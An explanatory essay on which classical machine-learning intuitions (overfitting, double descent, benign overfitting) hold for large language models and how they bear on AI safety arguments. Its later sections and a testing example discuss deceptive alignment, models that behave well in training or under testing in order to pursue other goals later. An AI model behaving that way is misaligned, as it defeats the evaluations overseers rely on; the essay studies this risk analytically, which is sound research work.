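# Which classical machine learning intuitions mislead safety reasoning about large models

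## What are the classical intuitions, and why does safety reasoning lean on them?

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Over several decades, researchers built up working intuitions about these programs, such as that large models overfit or that a model stops learning once its training is over. Most of these intuitions come from statistics and from neural networks far smaller than the large language models behind today's chatbots and AI agents. In AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it, some writers use these intuitions to argue that advanced AI is dangerous, and others use them to argue that it is not. Whether an intuition still holds for large models is a separate question from whether the safety conclusion follows from it.

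### Training error and test error

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters (in a neural network, mostly "weights"). Training adjusts the parameters to make the model's outputs match a set of examples. The average mismatch on those examples is the training error. People care about the generalization error, which is the average mismatch on all the new examples the model might be given. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so practitioners hold some examples back from training and measure the error on those, which is called the test error.

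The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between memorising and learning patterns with two students who prepare for an exam from old papers. Ellie memorises every past answer. Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns. Ellie gets a perfect score if the exam reuses old questions but may get nothing right if the questions are new, while Irene gets 90 percent either way. Measuring training error is like marking both students on the old papers, which puts Ellie first.

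Test error is a fair estimate of generalization error only if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same frequencies. Zhang and colleagues call this a strong assumption but say that some such assumption is necessary. Examples from one distribution give no grounds for predictions about a different one unless something connects the two. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use.

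### Capacity, bias and variance

A model's capacity is the range of patterns it can fit. A model with enough capacity can fit any labels, even random ones. If such a model fits its training data perfectly, that is no evidence that it has found a pattern, because it would have fit the data just as well if there were none. It may instead have overfit, which means fitting accidents of the training sample in a way that makes predictions on new data worse.

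Statisticians analyse this by splitting the expected error into parts. Suppose the true relation is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Training on a random sample gives a fitted model g, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different g. Write m(x) for the average prediction at x over all the samples one might draw. The derivation, as in the University of Michigan's *Bias-variance decomposition derivation* (2024), takes two steps. The first separates out the noise:

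E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] + σ²

The cross term drops out because the noise in a new observation averages zero and is independent of the training sample. The second step adds and subtracts m(x) inside the remaining square:

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] = (f(x) − m(x))² + E[(g(x) − m(x))²]

Here too the cross term is zero, since g(x) − m(x) averages zero by the definition of m. Together:

expected squared error = (f(x) − m(x))² + E[(g(x) − m(x))²] + σ² = bias² + variance + noise

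Bias is the systematic part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one sample or training run to another. The bias-variance formula is an identity, so it holds for any model and any training method. It doesn't imply that variance rises as models grow, which is a generalisation from examples.

The best-known example is in Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), which fits polynomials of rising degree to ten evenly spaced points on one period of a sine wave, with random noise added to each. A straight line cannot follow the wave, and ten fresh noisy points would give much the same line, so its error is mostly bias. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, one for each point, so it can pass exactly through all ten and have zero training error. But it swings wildly between the points, and its error on 100 fresh points is very large. Almost all of that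 error is variance, because the average of the ninth-degree curves fitted to many noisy samples would lie very close to the sine wave, although any single curve is far off. The problem is also visible in the coefficients, the largest of which is over a million, compared with about 1.3 for the straight line. Polynomials of degree three to eight did well on the fresh points.

The ninth-degree polynomial overfits far less with 100 data points instead of ten. Regularization, a general term for techniques that discourage overfitting, also helps. The most common technique, weight decay, adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. In Bishop's example, a small penalty reduced the largest coefficient from over a million to about 92 and brought the curve close to the sine wave. Zhang and colleagues show the same effect with 200 input variables and only 20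 training examples. The error on held-back data fell only when the penalty was added, while the training error fell without the penalty and rose with it.

Examples like these gave rise to the classical picture, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes as a U-shaped curve. As capacity grows, test error falls while bias shrinks, reaches a "sweet spot", and rises again as variance takes over. In large neural networks the error can then fall a second time, which researchers call double descent. Bishop himself warned that the number of parameters is not necessarily the right measure of complexity, and noted that a Bayesian statistician has no difficulty with models that have many more parameters than data points.

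When a model has more parameters than data points, many different settings of the parameters can fit the training data equally well, so the data alone don't determine which one training reaches. Inductive bias is whatever leads training to one of these solutions rather than another. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Lavie and colleagues point out that in linear regression, gradient descent starting from zero settles on the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters, even though the loss has no term favoring small parameters.

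### How developers make and use a large language model

A large language model is a neural network, often with many billions of parameters, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the parameters to improve the network's next-token predictions across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if human raters, another model or an automatic check scores them highly.

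After that, the weights usually stay fixed. A user supplies a prompt, and the model produces its reply one token at a time. Even with fixed weights, the model can get better at a task from examples or experience in the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

The curve-fitting example had one task, one loss and one source of data. A language model is trained on several objectives in turn, and users then give it inputs that nobody sampled in advance. These differences are reason enough to check the classical intuitions before relying on them.

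### Five intuitions

- More parameters mean more overfitting.
- Memorising goes with overfitting, and rare examples wash out of what a model learns.
- Learning ends when training ends.
- A model's competence ends where its training data end.
- The layers of a network build simple features into abstract ones.

Each intuition had a reasonable basis. Bishop's polynomial illustrates the one about parameters, and Ellie illustrates the one about memorising. The belief that learning ends with training matches the usual procedure of training a model, freezing it and then testing it. The belief about competence comes from assuming a single distribution, but it goes further than the theory, which doesn't guarantee success outside that distribution but doesn't guarantee failure there either. The picture of layers comes mostly from image-recognition networks, where researchers found detectors for edges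 in the early layers and for parts of objects in later ones.

### Why safety arguments need intuitions at all

Much of AI safety concerns systems that nobody has built. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) expect that artificial general intelligence could surpass people at many critical tasks. They argue that if developers trained such a system the way they train today's most capable models, it could learn to act deceptively and pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Because nobody can run this experiment, the argument has to rest on general beliefs about what training does to a network, and those beliefs come from smaller and weaker models.

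In a series of essays that opens with *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt examines how far such beliefs apply. He describes two camps. People who take what he calls the Engineering approach expect the problems of existing systems to continue or get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach reason about the limiting case of very advanced systems, often through thought experiments. Steinhardt started out closer to the Engineering camp but came to think both camps were missing something.

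He argued, against the engineers, that growth in size sometimes brings qualitative changes. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, could take on new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had explicitly trained them to do so. Machine translation went through similar upheavals. Researchers had spent years on hand-coded features for phrase-based systems, and neural networks made most of that work obsolete. Forecasts that extend current trends will miss changes like these.

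Against the philosophers, Steinhardt argued that findings about small models often survive such changes. His first case is adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate alterations that make a network err, which researchers discovered in 2013. As far as he knew, they still affected every neural network in 2022, and the main partial remedy was the same for all of them. His second case is data efficiency. From about 2016, papers showed that pretrained networks needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more pretraining data reduced the number further. If that trend continued, a model should eventually learn from a handful of examples, as GPT-3 did. Whether GPT-3's ability looked like a break or a continuation therefore depended on which quantity people had tracked. Steinhardt concluded that findings do carry over, but that working out which version of a finding will do so takes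 thought.

He was less sure about behaviour in unfamiliar situations. On a scale from 0 (completely random) to 10 (exactly as intended), he guessed that networks would score about 8 if their training data were reasonably diverse and their accuracy on familiar inputs was high. He labelled this a prediction. He also drew an analogy with molecular biology, where researchers studied viruses that infect bacteria and found principles that held for humans. One reader objected that those biologists knew what to look for because they already knew a good deal about humans, whereas nobody has that kind of knowledge about a future AI system.

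In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, Steinhardt names three reference classes for predicting future systems: current machine learning, human beings, and an imaginary perfect optimizer. The optimizer ignores most of what people know about real networks, but it can expose assumptions that are easy to miss with the other two. For instance, he asks what would happen if an agent learned mostly in context and little during training, a question that wouldn't occur to someone who assumes that learning ends with training. Such an agent's behaviour might depend less on what training had shaped and more on whatever drives it happened to have.

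In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems (such as brains, economies and ecosystems) 3, thought experiments 2 and human beings 0.3. He would accept twice as much weight on thought experiments as on current systems, but he thinks a five-to-one ratio in either direction is indefensible. These weights are one researcher's judgement. A commenter replied that they are hard to assign without a specific question, since future systems will probably resemble human beings in some respects and not in others. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to the intuitions, because whether one of them is trustworthy depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

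Training data also don't fully determine what existing models learn. In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Such a model would reach the lowest possible training loss, as would a model that really had the intended goal. Which one developers get therefore can't be settled by the data and "has to depend on the inductive bias of the training process".

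Steinhardt at first found this scenario "pretty crazy and implausible", mainly because machine learning systems did not work that way in his experience. He then realized that the scenario required long-term planning and an understanding of the training process, and the models of early 2022 were bad at both. Larger models might acquire both abilities, so he gave the intuition less weight. He still had other doubts, because a model would probably have a good representation of its intended reward before it could make long-term plans, and because detailed stories about the future almost always turn out wrong. He ended up thinking the scenario unlikely as written, but he did not find this very reassuring, because the outcome still depended on an inductive bias that nobody understood.

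### Three ways an intuition can mislead

An intuition may be false. For example, many people once assumed that a model that fits its training data perfectly must predict badly. Zhang and colleagues correctly state that, for a model that can fit arbitrary labels, low training error guarantees neither low nor high generalization error. An argument that relies on the false intuition loses that support, although its conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

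An intuition may also hold only under conditions different from those of large models. Bishop's ninth-degree polynomial overfits ten points badly and 100 points much less. Whether a model overfits therefore depends on the quantity of data, the noise level and the training method as well as the model. Before applying the intuition to a language model, one has to check which of those conditions still hold.

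The last possibility is harder to spot, because the intuition is true and the mistake lies in the next step. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and get no harmful answers. Classical statistics supports the inference that harmful answers are rare on prompts of that kind, probably below about 0.3 percent, but this does not show that the model is safe to release. At a million prompts a day, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 harmful answers daily. And if the model behaves differently when it can tell that nobody is testing it, the test results do not show how it will behave after release. More tests with no harmful answers would lower the 0.3 percent bound, but they would not reveal that difference in behavior.

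## Do larger models overfit more?

Larger models do overfit more under some conditions. A larger model can predict much worse than a smaller one when it is only just big enough to fit its training data exactly, the data contain errors, and nothing in training discourages extreme solutions. Adding parameters beyond that size often improves predictions. Most large language models stay well below that size in pretraining because they are trained on far more text than they could fit exactly. The intuition is therefore false as a general rule, but researchers can now state fairly precisely when it holds.

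### Networks that can fit anything

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Before training, they replaced the label of every training image with a random one. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100 percent accuracy on the random labels but 9.8 percent on test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

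Trained on the true labels without any explicit regularization, the same network also fitted the training images perfectly, but it classified 86 percent of the test images correctly. Adding weight decay and random cropping of the images raised the figure to 89 percent. The network had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set, but when the labels were related to the images, it learned patterns that also held for new images.

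A plain fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters also fitted the true training labels perfectly, but it got only 52 percent of the test images right. The two networks had about the same number of parameters and the same training accuracy, so the gap of more than 30 points must come from their inductive biases.

These results don't contradict the theorems of classical learning theory. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the central theorem concerns a whole class of models, such as every function a given network could compute. If the class has limited capacity and there is enough data, training error is probably close to true error for every model in the class at once. For a network that can fit random labels, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, but it doesn't imply that the network will generalize poorly.

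### The second descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a single test-error curve for small and large models. As a model grows, its test error first follows the classical U, falling and then rising. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and in many of the paper's experiments the error ended up lower than at the bottom of the U.

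One experiment trained a model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model computed fixed, random features of each image, and training adjusted only their weights. With 10,000 features, one per image, the model was useless as a classifier. With many more features, it became more accurate than the best of the small models. The corresponding threshold for a small neural network trained on 4,000 digits was about 40,000 parameters, because each image had ten outputs to fit.

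*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the peak back to work on simple linear models in 1989. Researchers later began to find it in the networks people used in practice.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, that differed only in layer width. They gave 15 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained each network for 4,000 epochs, or passes over the data. Test error fell as the networks widened, rose to a peak around the width at which a network could just fit all the labels, then fell again. Without the wrong labels, the peak on CIFAR-10 shrank to a plateau. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, test error peaked even without added wrong labels.

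They found the same pattern over training time. The test error of a large network fell at first, rose as the network came close to fitting every label, and fell again with further training. A medium-sized network, which could barely fit the data, followed the classical U, so stopping its training early was better.

More data could also hurt. A larger training set takes a larger model to fit, so the peak in test error moves to a larger model size. As a result, some medium-sized translation models did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000.

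To unify these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. This number grows with training time as well as model size. They hypothesize that extra complexity can hurt when this number is close to the number of training examples, and helps when it is well below or well above. They call the hypothesis informal because they had no principled way to set the cut-off for "almost no error" or to predict how wide the harmful range is.

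More recent work suggests that fitting the training data exactly is not enough to cause the second descent. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent wrong labels. All three first learned the correctly labelled images and later fitted the wrong labels about equally well. Test error then fell again only in the largest network, after about 7,000 epochs, while the two smaller ones showed no second descent within a million epochs.

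Double descent soon entered AI safety discussions. In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, Evan Hubinger inferred from it that larger models may be simpler.

### A worked example

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n training examples, each with p features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The outcome is a sum of the features weighted by b, plus noise with variance s, and |b|² is the sum of the squared true weights. When p is larger than n, the fitted model is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent reaches when starting from zero weights.

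The excess error is the expected squared error on a new example minus the unavoidable noise s. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved exact formulas for it. If the model includes every feature that matters, they reduce to:

excess error = s·p/(n − p − 1), for p ≤ n − 2

excess error = |b|²(1 − n/p) + s·n/(p − n − 1), for p ≥ n + 2

Between these ranges the expected error is infinite. The term with |b|² is squared bias, and the terms with s are variance. The table gives the values for n = 100 and |b|² = 1. Each row is a separate problem in which all p features matter, and the total signal is the same in every row.

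| Features p | Squared bias | Variance (s = 1) | Excess error (s = 1) | Excess error (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 11.11 | 11.20 | 2.31 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.92 |

Variance rises sharply near p = n because some combinations of features hardly vary in the sample. Fitting the noise along such a combination requires enormous weights. In new examples the combination varies normally, so these weights produce enormous errors.

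The variance falls again because the model still fits all the noise but spreads it over so many features that new predictions hardly change. Each training example is a p-dimensional vector. When p is much larger than n, these vectors are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about p. The model can then fit a noise term e in one example by adding e/p times that example's vector to its weights. This adds only about e²/p to the squared length of the weights and barely affects the fit to the other examples. Over n examples the total is about s·n/p, which is close to the exact variance when p is large.

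The bias grows for a related reason. The smallest exact solution lies in the space that the n arrows span, and on average this space captures only a share n/p of the squared length of b, so the model misses the rest.

The example also shows that large models can still predict poorly after a second descent. With s = 1, a model that ignored the data and always predicted zero would have an excess error of exactly 1, lower than every row in the table. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that in problems of this type, whenever the signal |b|² is no stronger than the noise s, error falls steadily beyond the threshold but only approaches the error of predicting zero. With less noise (s = 0.2), a model with 200 features beats predicting zero, but one with 50 features does much better.

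The formulas also show that more data can increase error, which *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines. With 100 features and s = 1, going from 50 examples to 90 raises the excess error from 1.5 to 10.1. With about 200 examples, the excess error falls to 1.0.

Larger models do better when smaller ones have to leave out something useful. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also consider a case with 40 examples and 100 features that all matter. The model receives a random selection of the features, and the missing ones act as additional noise. With a noise variance of 0.04, the total expected error is lowest, at about 0.67, when the model uses all 100 features. Predicting zero gives an error of 1.04. But if an expert adds the most important features first, the best model has no more features than there are examples. The classical advice therefore works better for a few well-chosen variables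 than for thousands of weak ones.

### Removing the peak

The formulas describe training without regularization. Hastie and colleagues also studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. They found that when the features were independent and equally scaled, ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty did better than the smallest exact fit at every model size, and the peak disappeared. When small models left out useful features, the best size for tuned ridge regression was near p = n, where the model without a penalty does worst. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests each candidate penalty on held-back data, is enough to find a good one.

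One exception may resemble neural networks more closely. If a few hidden factors drive the outcome and every feature is a noisy measurement of those factors, each additional feature helps to estimate them. Error can then keep falling as the model grows, and the best penalty for very large models is close to zero.

Early stopping works much like ridge regression, because gradient descent that starts from small weights doesn't have time to produce very large ones. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this point as part of a wider argument that double descent is an edge case. Developers normally regularize their models, so they rarely see the peak in test error. Jeffares and van der Schaar still think double descent is a useful test for general theories of deep learning, but they see little value in explaining it for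 its own sake.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Researchers use the term benign overfitting for models that fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. The name is awkward, because a fit that doesn't worsen predictions is not overfitting in the usual sense. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, give precise definitions, based on what happens to the test error as the amount of noisy training data grows without limit:

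- Benign: the error approaches the lowest that any model could achieve.
- Tempered: the error settles above that minimum but stays finite, and in classification stays better than guessing.
- Catastrophic: the error grows without limit or, in classification, becomes as bad as guessing.

A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example shows tempered overfitting. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, it copies a wrong label about 10 percent of the time, however many examples it has. A polynomial with just enough coefficients to pass through every point, like Bishop's, overfits catastrophically, as do many models at the peak of double descent.

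Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image network to tell animals from vehicles, with different shares of the training labels flipped. When the network fitted the flipped labels exactly, its test error rose with the share of flipped labels and stayed elevated as the training set grew, a pattern called tempered overfitting. On handwritten digits, a network trained for one epoch approached the best possible error, but its overfitting was tempered when it trained until it fitted every label.

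Several proofs show that overfitting can be benign, but many assume that the number of input dimensions grows with the amount of data. Mallinar and colleagues hold that number fixed, which is more realistic for a given task. Overfitting in ordinary networks trained to an exact fit is better described as "tempered", and label errors still do harm.

### How much of this is new?

Some researchers think the surprise was never justified. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that simple models show the same behaviour and that theories several decades old explain it. His central idea is a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others. For example, someone who wants to avoid overfitting could allow only quadratic curves, or they could allow polynomials up to degree 15 and make the penalty on each coefficient grow with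 its degree. The penalised fit then uses high powers only when the data require them. Wilson compared these two approaches and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 on three target functions. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two at every quantity of data.

A comment on a blog post about double descent shows how much depends on which solutions training favours. In the post, Nakkiran and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000 to noisy points from a cubic curve, and the fit stayed close to the true curve. A reader pointed out that they had built it from standard Legendre polynomials, whose scaling leads gradient descent to favour low degrees. When the reader rescaled the Legendre polynomials to the same size, the fit overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed that the choice mattered, but added that the rescaled high-degree fit was still better than one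 of degree 20, because it was fairly smooth with narrow spikes at the data points, whereas the degree-20 curve was wrong over a wide range.

Wilson also offers a theorem. Before seeing the data, give every possible solution h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every solution satisfies:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

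The formula uses the weight of the solution that training found, not the number of possible solutions. If shorter descriptions get more weight, then with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a solution that takes about 1,400 bits to describe has a true error at most ten percentage points above its training error. The bound can be useful even for a network with millions of parameters if the network compresses well enough. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the error of one such network on CIFAR-10 to 16.6 percent.

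Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that appeal to simplicity because, in their view, no theorem links the simplicity of an individual model, such as small weights or a short description, to good predictions. Wilson's theorem doesn't provide this link, because it holds for any weighting of solutions fixed in advance, including one that favours complicated solutions. The theorem's guarantee improves with a good guess about the solution, so simplicity helps only if simple solutions tend to be right. Wilson thinks they do, because real-world data also tend to have short descriptions. This claim about real-world data is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

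Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, make a different argument, that the familiar plots measure complexity wrongly. They re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments on methods other than neural networks. In one, the number of parameters grows first by adding leaves to a single decision tree and then, once the tree fits the data, by averaging more trees. The second descent starts exactly at this switch, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier or later. Linear regression makes a similar switch at p = n, where extra features stop adding weights that the data determine and start improving the set of features the model works with.

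Curth and colleagues then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. In all these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. In the worked example, this gives about 1,000 effective parameters for p = 90, 1,111 for p = 110, 101 for p = 200 and 11 for p = 1,000. When they plotted test error against this measure, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

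The argument shows convincingly that the raw parameter count is a poor measure of complexity. It is weaker as an explanation, because in linear regression the effective parameter count is the variance multiplied by n/s, so error is expected to rise with it. Curth and colleagues also did not analyze deep networks, and whether the same account works there is an open question.

### Where language models sit

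In all these experiments, training either fits the data exactly or comes close. Pretraining a language model is different because developers usually train it on most of its text only about once. DeepMind's Chinchilla, released in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Belkin and colleagues had already made a similar point about ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand classes. They estimated that a network would need around a billion parameters to fit it exactly, more than many networks had, and concluded that the classical regime was the better guide there.

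Opinions differ on how to classify language models. Lavie and colleagues recommend using more parameters than data for costly models that developers train only once, because with fewer parameters the result depends heavily on choosing the right model size. Wilson notes that many language models do not have more parameters than data, and token counts support this for pretraining.

A single pass also changes what training error measures. Each batch of text is new to the model, apart from passages that occur many times on the web, so the model's loss on the batch before its weights update is close to a test loss. A gap between training and test error is therefore unlikely to develop, and there is no exact fit after which a second descent could begin. This may partly explain why, as Jeffares and van der Schaar report, double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve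 with size, though they point to regularization.

Neither the U-shaped curve nor double descent directly describes ordinary pretraining. Larger models do better in pretraining mainly because they can capture more of the structure in a very large body of text. Whether they also memorise parts of it is a separate question, which researchers study by estimating a model's capacity in bits per parameter. Fine-tuning is closer to the classical setting, since developers often make several passes over a much smaller set of examples.

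### When the text runs out

The single pass depends on a large supply of fresh text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when developers have to repeat text because the supply is limited. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. For a fixed amount of computation, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as new text. With more repetition the benefit shrank, and eventually further computation on the same text added nothing.

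Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to get the best model from a fixed body of text with no limit on computation. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens. With standard settings, making more passes and adding more parameters both eventually led to overfitting, as the old intuition predicts. The best weight decay was about 30 times stronger than usual, and with this stronger penalty, loss fell steadily as the models grew. In this setting, whether larger models overfitted more depended on the penalty, as it does in the regression example.

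Kim and colleagues got further gains from ensembles, in which several separately trained models average their predictions. Averaging mainly reduces variance, so the gains suggest that variance was still a substantial part of the error. They estimated that their best combination of methods could match the standard approach with about one-fifth of the data. When they trained a single model one-eighth the size of an ensemble to imitate it, that model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit.

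These results matter more as computing power grows faster than the supply of text. If developers repeat their data many times to compensate, overfitting will again become a practical problem in pretraining, and they will have to choose regularization to suit the model's size and the number of passes.

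## Are larger models simpler, and would that favour deceptive ones?

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger inferred from double descent that larger models may be simpler. He saw this as a reason for alarm, arguing in 2019 that simplicity favours a dangerous kind of model. His claim about size holds at most for models that fit their training data exactly, and only for some meanings of "simple". His 2022 argument that training tends to produce deceptive models barely uses double descent, so the weakness of the claim about size does little to refute it.

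### The 2019 argument

Hubinger was worried about learned optimizers, or mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves work by searching for outputs that score well on some objective. For example, a game-playing network is a mesa-optimizer if it compares possible moves by how close they bring it to a coin, but not if it consists only of separate rules, such as jumping at every gap. A mesa-optimizer's own objective, called its mesa-objective, may differ from the one its developers used in training.

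Hubinger's argument in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) runs as follows:

- Among models that fit the same training data exactly, larger ones predict better on new data.
- They all fit the data equally well, so the difference must come from the inductive bias of training.
- That bias is roughly a preference for simple solutions, so the larger models must be simpler.
- Mesa-optimizers are simple, compressed solutions, so the pressure towards them doesn't disappear as models grow.

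He meant that larger models have less "essential complexity", which leaves out the noise in their weights, but he had no way to measure it. He did not mean that they have lower Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, because such a program would have to reproduce the noise, and a large network's weights contain a lot of it.

Hubinger argued that inductive bias still matters as datasets and models grow. Beyond the interpolation threshold, the fit to the training data can't improve any further, so all further gains come from the bias. He was responding to people who had inferred the opposite from Bayesian statistics, where the prior, the weight given to each hypothesis before seeing the data, matters less as data accumulate. One reader pointed out that more data reduces the bias's influence, while a larger model trained on the same data increases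 it. Developers of language models increase both data and model size, so double descent alone can't show which effect is larger.

### Better predictions are not proof of simplicity

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a model is simple because it predicts well. Hubinger defended it with Occam's razor, arguing that if two hypotheses fit equally well and one generalizes better, that one must be simpler. But even if simple hypotheses tend to predict well, a hypothesis that predicts well need not be simple. Nakkiran and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand why gradient descent finds good models beyond the threshold.

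In the regression example from the previous section, adding features beyond the threshold can keep shrinking the fitted weights while the predictions get worse. Beyond the threshold, the expected squared length of the weights is |b|²·n/p + s·n/(p − n − 1). With n = 100, |b|² = 1 and s = 0.2, it falls from 3.13 at 110 features to 0.70 at 200 and 0.12 at 1,000. At the same noise level, the excess error in the earlier table also falls between 110 and 200 features, but it is higher at 1,000 than at 200.

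There is better evidence for the narrower claim that larger models which fit the data can be simpler as measured by effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. Wilson shows that this measure closely tracks the second descent in both an image network and a linear model.

Another objection, from a reader of *Inductive biases stick around*, was that the second descent disappears with early stopping, when developers end training as soon as the error on held-back data stops improving. He thought larger models and better inductive biases both improve performance smoothly across the whole range of sizes. A second reader accepted that double descent happens in some situations but doubted that it happens in most realistic ones. Both objections apply to ordinary language-model pretraining, which never reaches an exact fit. Hubinger had limited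 his claim to models with zero training error, and he agreed that larger models can be more complex when they don't reach it.

A third reader objected to the word "simple", which in machine learning can mean either smooth or briefly describable. A tall square wave, which jumps between two values, has a short description but is not smooth. Weight decay makes a model smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights to fewer digits shortens the description without making the model smoother. The case for mesa-optimizers rests on short descriptions, but much of the evidence about gradient descent concerns small weights and smoothness. The reader added that even if gradient descent did favour short descriptions, it might find short solutions that are not optimizers.

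A search procedure is short as a computer program because the program can repeat the same instructions in a loop. A basic neural network uses each weight only once per input, so training would have to build a separate copy of those instructions for every repetition. This objection is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, because each token they produce becomes input for the next step.

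### The 2022 argument

In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger assumed that training is so varied and demanding that a successful model must fully understand what its developers want. He compared three classes of model that would all behave perfectly in such training:

- Internally aligned: the model's objective is the intended one.
- Corrigibly aligned: the model's objective is to find out what the developers want and do it.
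- Deceptively aligned: the model has some other long-term objective and behaves well in training in order to pursue it later.

He illustrated them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, about three people who follow the Bible. Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal obeys because he doesn't want to go to hell.

Like Steinhardt, Hubinger concluded that inductive bias must determine which of these models training produces. Because he thought nobody understood that bias well, he worked through two possibilities. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can end in very different models, depending on what each network learns during training, whereas under low path dependence they reach essentially the same simple solution. He described these as the ends of a continuum and leaned slightly towards low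 path dependence.

His main evidence for high path dependence came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers fine-tuned it many times on the same data, and some of the resulting models generalized very differently from others. Reinforcement learning can be even less predictable, since the same setup sometimes works well and sometimes learns almost nothing.

Hubinger cited grokking as evidence of low path dependence. In grokking, a small network learns an exact algorithm for an arithmetic task long after it has fitted its training examples. A member of an earlier audience pointed out that this experiment used weight decay and that the effect vanished without it, so an explicit penalty was partly responsible. Hubinger also cited work by Chris Mingard and colleagues that compares gradient descent with random sampling. The BERT result seems closer to current practice,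 because developers also build their products by further training a pretrained model.

#### If the path matters

Hubinger argued that early in training a model picks up proxies, or rough stand-ins for the intended goal. In a game where the coin is always at the right edge of the screen, "go right" is a proxy for "get the coin". The model becomes internally aligned if its proxies become perfect before it learns that it is in training. Hubinger considered this unlikely because improving the proxies and improving the model's knowledge of the world both bring diminishing returns, so training would improve the two together.

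The model would then eventually know more about what its developers want than its proxies express. Training could close this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer to that knowledge, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer has to be exact. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but not if a human raised it. Training could instead extend the proxies into long-term goals. A model that aims to collect coins far into the future has a reason to do whatever its training rewards now, and Hubinger thought this change would be small and immediately improve performance. After that, the particular goal would no longer affect the model's behaviour in training, so training would not tend to correct it.

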